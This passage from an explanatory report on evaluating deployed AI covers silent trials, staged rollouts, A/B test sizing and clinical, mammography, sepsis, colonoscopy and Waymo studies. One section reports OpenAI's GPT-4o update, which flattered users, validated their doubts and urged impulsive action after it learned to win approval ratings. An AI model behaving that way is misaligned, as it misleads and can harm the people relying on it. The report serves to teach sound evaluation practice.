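| Full randomised trial | A random group, with planned follow-up | Its effect on an outcome chosen in advance, such as illness |

### Shadow running

In shadow running, also called a silent trial, the system processes live cases and stores its outputs without showing them to the people making decisions. *The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

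Shadow running also gives cleaner ground truth than a team will have after launch, because a hidden warning cannot prompt a doctor to give the treatment that prevents the predicted illness. But shadow running doesn't show how people will respond to the outputs. *AI as an intervention* therefore recommends silent trials for checking a model under natural conditions, ideally against an early outcome related to the one that matters. It recommends randomised trials for measuring the effect on patients.

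Silent trials work better for a model that scores scans than for a chatbot, because a chatbot user's next message responds to the answer on the screen, not to the hidden one from the system being tested. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a team gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, waits, and then extends it to more. The wait, or soak period, gives faults time to appear while few people are exposed.

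A system can show no harm in the first stage of a rollout and still harm many people after full release. If harms are independent and none appears among n users, the team can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 3/n there is still a 5% chance of seeing no harm. For 10,000 users, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which would mean 150,000 people harmed if the product had 500 million users.

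Staged release is more useful for catching faults that internal tests miss for practical reasons. InfoQ (2026) reported three faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that the company's tests had missed. Staff used different builds from the public, one fault appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality after a change to the model's standing instructions. Anthropic said it would have more staff use the exact public builds, test changes to those instructions more broadly, and add soak periods and gradual rollouts.

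A few days without problems may not be enough to rule out a fault that comes and goes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers from August to early September 2025.

Early users may also differ from everyone else, especially if they volunteered. If the team picks them at random and keeps similar users on the old version for comparison, the staged release becomes an A/B test.

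### How many users an A/B test needs

An A/B test randomly gives each user one of two versions and compares the results. The number of users it needs depends on how common the outcome is and how small a difference the team wants to detect:

n per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

To compare two rates, a team needs about n = 16p(1 − p)/d² users in each group, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. With this many users, a team that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference, √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of detection, d must be about 2.8 times the standard error, and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

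Suppose a new version raises the share of users who complain from 2.0% to 2.5%. The team needs about 14,000 users per group to detect the change. If the new version instead doubles the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 users, the team needs about 240,000 per group. A test with 20,000 users per group would probably detect the rise in complaints. But it would produce, on average, two cases of serious harm with the old version and four with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

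By the same rule, a team would need about 3,000 independent tasks for each version to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, so a narrow set of tests can miss a small drop in quality.

The rule assumes that every observation is independent, but messages from the same person tend to be alike. A team that counts messages instead of users must multiply the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

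Here m is the number of messages per user and ρ is the correlation between messages from the same user. With 26 messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 3.5 times as many messages as the simple rule gives. The same correction applies to patients who share a doctor.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Increasing the sample size does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

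Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff talk to the model, checks its safety, and then runs an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. For this update, the automated test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

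Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company launched the update despite the testers' unease because the numbers showed that users had responded well.

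The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

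OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together caused the problem by weakening the main signal limiting sycophancy. One of these changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

People may well have liked the update, as the A/B test indicated. Testing more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. The developers also used ratings in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to pass the test. A safer design would include at least one measure they had not used in training, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong.

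OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models first with volunteers, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not publish the A/B results or a record of how often its testers' doubts had proved correct. Without that record, it is hard to know how many good updates the new rule would delay.

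### Stepped introduction across sites

Hospitals often cannot give different versions of a tool to different patients, or train all their staff at once. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool, and researchers randomise the order in which sites adopt it. *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions* describes a trial in which hospitals will adopt software for patients with severe brain injury in this way over 30 months, and each will keep using it until the trial ends.

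The random order matters because results may change over time for other reasons. Suppose a new guideline cuts errors everywhere from 10% to 8% during the year and the tool has no effect. A hospital that adopted the tool in June and compared its results before and after would credit the tool with the improvement. In a stepped trial, the hospitals still waiting would see the same fall in errors, and analysts could subtract it.

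In a trial at the University of Wisconsin, researchers randomised the order in which clinicians received software that drafts clinical notes from conversations. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, introducing the tool to all clinicians at once was impractical. When an organisation has to phase in a tool anyway, randomising the order provides evidence of what the tool caused, with little extra work.

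The weakness of staggered rollouts is that they often involve few sites. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the protocol for a Korean trial in four hospitals, which finished recruiting in March 2026 and whose first results are expected to be submitted in 2027. If four hospitals start one at a time, there are only 24 possible orders, so a coincidence at one hospital, such as a change of management, could noticeably distort the result even with thousands of patients per hospital.

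### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, the Kenyan company whose clinicians gave the AI Consult assistant almost perfect ratings, later tested a new version by giving it to only some clinicians. The new version ran automatically as clinicians filled in a patient's record, so they no longer had to press a button. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell indicated advice, and a red alert appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge.

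Before building the new version, Penda checked 100 random cases from the original. One had too little information to assess, and Penda judged none of the advice in the other 99 unsafe. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of unsafe advice of up to about 3%, so the audit could justify a careful trial but not much more.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Within each clinic, Penda in effect paired clinicians and randomly chose one of each pair to have the tool. Some clinicians left before the study began, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. For those without it, AI Consult ran in shadow mode so the team could see which alerts they would have received. The paper gives the total as 39,849 visits, but its two groups, of 20,589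 and 18,990, add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every kind:

| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% interval) | Reduction from 1 March (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
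| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

From March, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so errors were still very common.

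The physicians judged only written records, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. A clinician who asked the same questions but recorded more of the answers would seem to have improved. This could explain part of the large effect on history-taking, but it explains the fall in wrong prescriptions less convincingly. When two of OpenAI's language models graded the records, the measured reduction in treatment errors was even larger, at about 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that a model may give higher ratings to records that another model has helped to correct.

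### What Penda changed when clinicians ignored the alerts

Penda tracked the share of visits in which AI Consult's final judgement was still red in at least one category. At the start of the study, this "left in red" rate was 35 to 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who could not, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so it looked into why clinicians were not using them.

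Staff watched clinicians at every clinic and found that AI Consult often responded too late because the model was receiving so many requests at once. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. After surveys and online discussions revealed other problems, the team adjusted the instructions so that the tool stopped requesting tests the clinics did not have or patient history that clinicians did not routinely collect. Earlier testing had exposed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another.

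Some causes lay in how clinicians worked. Some wrote up visits afterwards, so the advice came when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit. It also appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to demonstrate the tool, and showed each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

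Korom and colleagues attribute the larger effect after 1 March to the coaching campaign. This is plausible, but nobody randomised the coaching, and the intervals for the two periods overlap for every type of error. Since only the AI group received the coaching, the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the campaign, and a clinic that bought the software but skipped the campaign should expect a smaller effect.

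Clinicians in the AI group also began to trigger fewer red alerts. Their rate of initial red alerts fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed at 45 to 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, but the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoid red alerts, particularly since Penda was ranking them on a related measure. The alerts did track quality, however. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits whose final treatment alert was red and 34% of those that ended green.

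The effect on patients was unclear. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.23). Detecting a difference that small would take about 25,000 patients per group, and the study had answers from fewer than 8,000 in each. Patients' own reports can also be misleading. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine. Visits also took longer with the tool, typically 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

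### The randomised trial that followed

Researchers from Kenya and Britain, working with three of the Penda staff behind the first study, began a full randomised trial at Penda four days after that study ended. OpenAI had funded the first study and helped analyse it. It supplied Penda with computing credits and technical advice for AI Consult, but had no role in designing or analysing the second study. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

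The researchers randomly allocated 103 clinicians and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Interviewers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and independent physicians judged each possible failure.

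Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, AI-group clinicians saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, and at another only 90 of 675. If failures were more common at clinics like the first, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

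The trial was too small to confirm the effect it may have found. Agweyu and colleagues had planned to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1% and assumed a design effect of 1.5 because each clinician saw many patients. Their best estimate was a smaller reduction, of five failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 patients per group, or 16,500 with the design effect. For rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions, simulations suggested that more than 100,000 patients would be needed, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

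The written records improved again. Physicians were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter.

Unlike Penda's earlier campaign, the study by Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, which may have reduced its effect. The four-day gap may also have mattered, because any clinicians in the new comparison group who had used AI Consult in the first study could have kept the habits they learned from it. On the combined evidence, AI Consult improves records and plans, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients healthier.

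### Mammography in Sweden

The Swedish mammography trial had ten times as many participants and measured its main outcome over two years. Two radiologists normally read each screening X-ray in Sweden. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes an alternative in which software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marks suspicious areas.

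After each X-ray, a computer randomly assigned the examination to the AI procedure or to standard reading, so neither the woman nor the person taking the images knew her group, but the radiologists did. The team planned a safety check after 80,000 women had joined, and would accept the AI procedure as safe only if it found more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. In both groups, 1.5% of women were recalled for a false alarm.

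*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18.

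The trial nevertheless met its main goal of showing that the AI procedure was not much worse. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the saving in work. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside that limit. Confirming a real fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women would take about 600,000 women in each group.

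The higher detection rate is encouraging, but some cancers found at screening would never have caused illness, and finding more of them raises the rate without helping anyone. The number of interval cancers, which screening missed, is a better guide to benefit. The trial was also limited to one reading centre with experienced radiologists, one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software.

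A larger British trial, EDITH, will cover more varied conditions. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with enrolment due to start in May 2026. One group will have standard reading, another will have AI in place of the second reader, and in the third, AI will determine how many people read each image. Even with 220,000 women per group, EDITH could be too small to detect a fall in interval cancers as small as the Swedish one.

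### Consent and fairness

In Sweden, the invitation to screening told women about the trial, and those who did not opt out took part. The ethics authority waived written consent. EDITH uses the same approach. If a woman opts out, two experts will read her images without AI, according to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*. An opt-out design keeps the sample close to the whole population, so the results apply more widely, but a woman who barely glanced at the letter has not agreed in any strong sense.

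Studies that ask everyone for consent lose more participants. Korom and colleagues relied on a general form patients had signed to allow research use of their records, and still had to exclude 22% of eligible visits. Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from patients and clinicians, and excluded 570 patients because their clinician had not consented.

The standard for consent is less clear for chatbots. OpenAI does not mention asking the people in its A/B tests for permission. After the GPT-4o update, it proposed a testing stage with volunteers, who would have agreed to take part, but people who sign up to try new models are unlikely to be typical of those who turn to a chatbot in distress.

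Withholding a tool can also be unfair. Researchers usually consider a randomised trial ethical if there is equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which group will do better. After the first Penda study, Korom told TIME, "We probably wouldn’t want our clinicians to be completely without this." But the later trial did not find a clear benefit to patients, so there was more uncertainty than the error rates had suggested. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a Brazilian stepped-wedge trial, acknowledges a similar debate about delayed access. This design eventually gives every site the tool, which is fair if the tool works, but the rollout happens before the trial has shown whether it does.

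Shadow running can hide urgent warnings from clinicians who could act on them. In Penda's first study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group. AI Consult had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Nobody knows whether the alerts would have saved the patient. An infant in the group with AI Consult also died after red alerts, at a time when the tool did not display them reliably. A team could arrange in advance for someone outside the study to check the most urgent hidden alerts and step in. That would make the two groups slightly more alike, which is a small drawback if the alerts concern life and death.

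### When one group affects the other

Experiments rely on the new version affecting only the people who get it. At Penda, the two groups of clinicians worked side by side, and one clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Such spillover usually makes a tool look less effective than it is. If AI cuts errors from 50% to 40%, and the comparison group picks up a quarter of the benefit from colleagues, that group's error rate falls to 47.5% and the measured gain shrinks from 10 points to 7.5.

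Randomising whole clinics would prevent most of this but would need far more clinics. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.0056 between patients of the same clinician. With that correlation, a group of any size provides no more information than 1/ρ independent patients, or about 180. If patients at the same clinic were correlated to the same degree, 16 clinics could provide no more information than about 2,850 independent patients, and the trial needed about 6,000.

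Another option is to alternate between study conditions over time. EDITH will randomise clinic days, and in Sweden each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. Habits may still carry over between sessions. For example, a radiologist who has learned from the software's marks may read better without them, which would again make the software's benefit look smaller than it is.

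Spillover can also make a tool look more effective than it is. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial of software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the reading queue. The researchers randomised days, not patients. If they had randomised patients on the same day, X-rays in the AI group could have pushed those in the comparison group further back, and that delay would have inflated the time the software appeared to save.

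## Comparison studies of systems in service

A randomised trial is possible only if someone can still control who gets a system. Once hundreds of hospitals have bought it, or staff are free to use it as they like, researchers usually have to compare groups they did not assign. These observational studies can cover more people and more years than most trials, and can examine effects that trials rarely measure, such as how well doctors work when the AI is off. But the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the system.

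| Comparison | Example | Common reason it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Polish doctors' detection of bowel growths | Something else changed in the same months |
| Site against site | A sepsis model in four US health systems | The sites treat different patients |
| Users against non-users | German radiologists with and without AI | People choose when to use the tool |
| System against a human benchmark | Driverless taxis and human drivers | The two sides record events differently |

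Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but not for those they have missed, however large the sample.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then tested it on their own patients (external validation). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in these studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Andrew Wong led one of the critical evaluations, published in 2021.

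Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one likely reason version 1 did badly is that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions partly reflected that suspicion. In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed such criticisms and that each hospital could tune on data from its own past patients.

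Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Version 2 sent the alerts while version 1 ran hidden in the background. Both versions scored the same patients, so differences between patients or seasons could not explain a gap in their performance. The team set each version's alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

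| Range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The revision was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. The 60% figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases it caught. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the team excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

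The definition of sepsis may also have favoured version 2. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert from version 2 could prompt those steps and so help make the alert count as correct, while a hidden alert from version 1 could not. Wong and colleagues reply that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, and that version 1 had been sending alerts before it. This is reassuring, but the overall rate could stay the same even if the recorded cases shifted towards patients whom version 2 had flagged.

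In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. Its AUROC was 0.89, so the influence of alerts probably doesn't explain most of its good results elsewhere. The same predictions scored 0.94 under the sepsis definition used for reporting hospital quality and 0.85 under one used for public health surveillance.

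Easy cases also raised the score. About 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning matters most, the AUROC was only 0.75.

Comparisons between sites are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Version 2 did worst at the two specialist centres, but this may be because they had more patients with complex illnesses and more sepsis that began late in a hospital stay, rather than because they used it badly. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected.

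Neither study tested whether the model saves lives. Hospitals can also benefit from the better version only if they install it. By Epic's count, 95 organisations used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 still used version 1.

### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women who had breast screening at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination. Software from Vara tagged examinations it classified as clearly normal. It also showed a warning, called the "safety net", when a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious. The study, known as PRAIM, put an examination in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer for the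 report.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they chose a viewer. Some read the normal examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software, which had better tools for difficult images. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the group without AI. The group without AI therefore contained more women likely to have cancer, which made the AI look less useful than it was.

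In the raw results, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of 8%. The sorting had a large effect on this difference. In the published counts for examinations without a normal tag, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 12.5 without, a difference of 25%.

Eisemann and colleagues had not foreseen this behaviour and had to change their analysis. They estimated e, the probability that an examination would be in the AI group given its radiologists and its tag. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 − e and each one in the other group by e. Suppose one pair of radiologists used AI for 90 of 100 normal examinations. Those 90 would count for 0.1 each and the other ten for 0.9 each, so each group would have a total weight of nine. After weighting, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the other,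 a difference of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7 to 30.8). The share of women recalled for further tests was about the same in both groups.

The team, which included staff from Vara, chose this method after learning about the bias, but tested it on simulated data first. It also ran a placebo analysis, in which an intervention that did nothing should show no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. That interval is too wide to support Eisemann and colleagues' conclusion that no bias remained, although a remaining bias of a few per cent would shrink the benefit without removing it.

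The Swedish randomised trial found nearly the same gain, one extra cancer per 1,000 women. This agreement makes it more believable that AI helps radiologists find more cancers. It is not a strict test of the German adjustment, because most images in the Swedish AI group were read by only one radiologist, while in Germany two radiologists read every image.

Neither study has shown whether the extra detections help women. PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but 0.6 of that was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether fewer cancers appear between screening rounds.

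*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a British study that tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms. Because the researchers had 39 months of later records, they could count cancers that the original readers had missed. The software detected 54.1% of all cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The team also ran the software on live images at 12 sites, without affecting care. These images differed enough from the earlier ones that the software needed a new threshold.

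### Doctors' skill when the AI is off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Trials usually measure how well doctors do with these marks, but Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without them once AI had become part of their routine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 without AI in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

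If this was a loss of skill, patients would be worse off whenever the software was unavailable. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed over those months could be the cause. The interval also matches one calculated as if all 1,443 procedures were independent, although only 19 doctors performed them.

A change in the mix of patients could have a large effect on detection rates. In a later Norwegian study, doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, and in 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. At those rates, detection would fall by six points if the first group's share of all patients fell by 15 percentage points and the second group's rose by the same amount. Budzyń's team adjusted for other factors, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI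 was introduced. A simple change in the recorded mix of patients is therefore an unlikely explanation, but unrecorded differences could still account for the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
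|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The part of their gain that the less experienced doctors seem to have kept is mostly due to a change in which of them performed the colonoscopies. Three of these doctors performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, and two of those three had the lowest detection rates at the start. If every doctor had kept the same detection rate as before AI, the group's rate in the last phase would still have been 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors and found no significant change in skill in either group.

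For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but it includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would matter to patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which a less attentive doctor might miss first.

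A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection held steady over three years after AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve with practice over that long, which could hide a loss caused by AI. This caveat also applies to the less experienced group in their own study. The Polish result is best treated as an early warning. A hospital could investigate it by scheduling some unaided procedures throughout the year and comparing its doctors with others who do not yet have AI.

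Finding more adenomas is only a step towards preventing deaths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that long-term studies of deaths are still lacking. A large ongoing study, ACCEPT, should help show whether AI reduces cancer and deaths from it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several US cities. Researchers can't randomly assign a city's journeys to human and automated drivers for years, so they compare crash rates per mile. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

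| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 2.49 in Los Angeles. If Waymo's San Francisco record were compared with the Los Angeles benchmark, its injury crash rate would be 73% lower than that of human drivers instead of 90% lower.

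Waymo's crashes are recorded more completely than human drivers' crashes, which is a serious problem for comparing them. Federal rules require Waymo to report any contact that causes damage or injury, and 41% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers often report nothing to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes. Without that correction, the human injury crash rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. The correction is a national estimate that may not fit each city, but Waymo's rate is lower even without it.

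The figure for serious injuries is based on few crashes. The published reduction implies that Waymo's vehicles had about three, where human drivers would have had 58. Even if the human benchmark is exact, a count of three is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%, because small counts vary by chance. Some cases are also missing because Waymo had not yet obtained the police report, and three more would lower the estimated reduction to 90%.

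The mileage is still small for comparing death rates. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet with the same rate would have a 7% chance of driving 271 million miles without one. Analysts also cautioned that the results may not apply elsewhere, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Critics can also object that the average driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company said it was looking for a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver", but it still compares its published crash rates with the average. Careful drivers would have to have injury crashes 82% less often than average to match Waymo's rate.

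Researchers have tested part of this objection with insurance claims, which also avoid the gaps in police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all drivers and 90% lower than those for people driving the newest cars, many of which have automatic safety features, so the older cars in the comparison explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

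*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of driverless cars from Waymo and its competitor Cruise with that of human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than the human drivers', while Cruise's was much higher. Both companies had driven about a million miles or less, so the estimates were rough.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, but it identifies the federal crash reports it used so that outsiders can check its counts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among automated and human-driven cars. Collisions at junctions made up a smaller share of the automated cars' crashes, which fits Waymo's finding that its injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the benchmark. Comparing crash types cannot show which driver crashes less often, but it provides a check that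 needs no mileage figures.

Waymo's advantage has also lasted as the service has grown, which a short trial could not have shown. An early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes, and the latest found 82%. Individual crashes and recalls still matter, because a particular fault can be hidden by a low average.

### Programmers who produced twice as much

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

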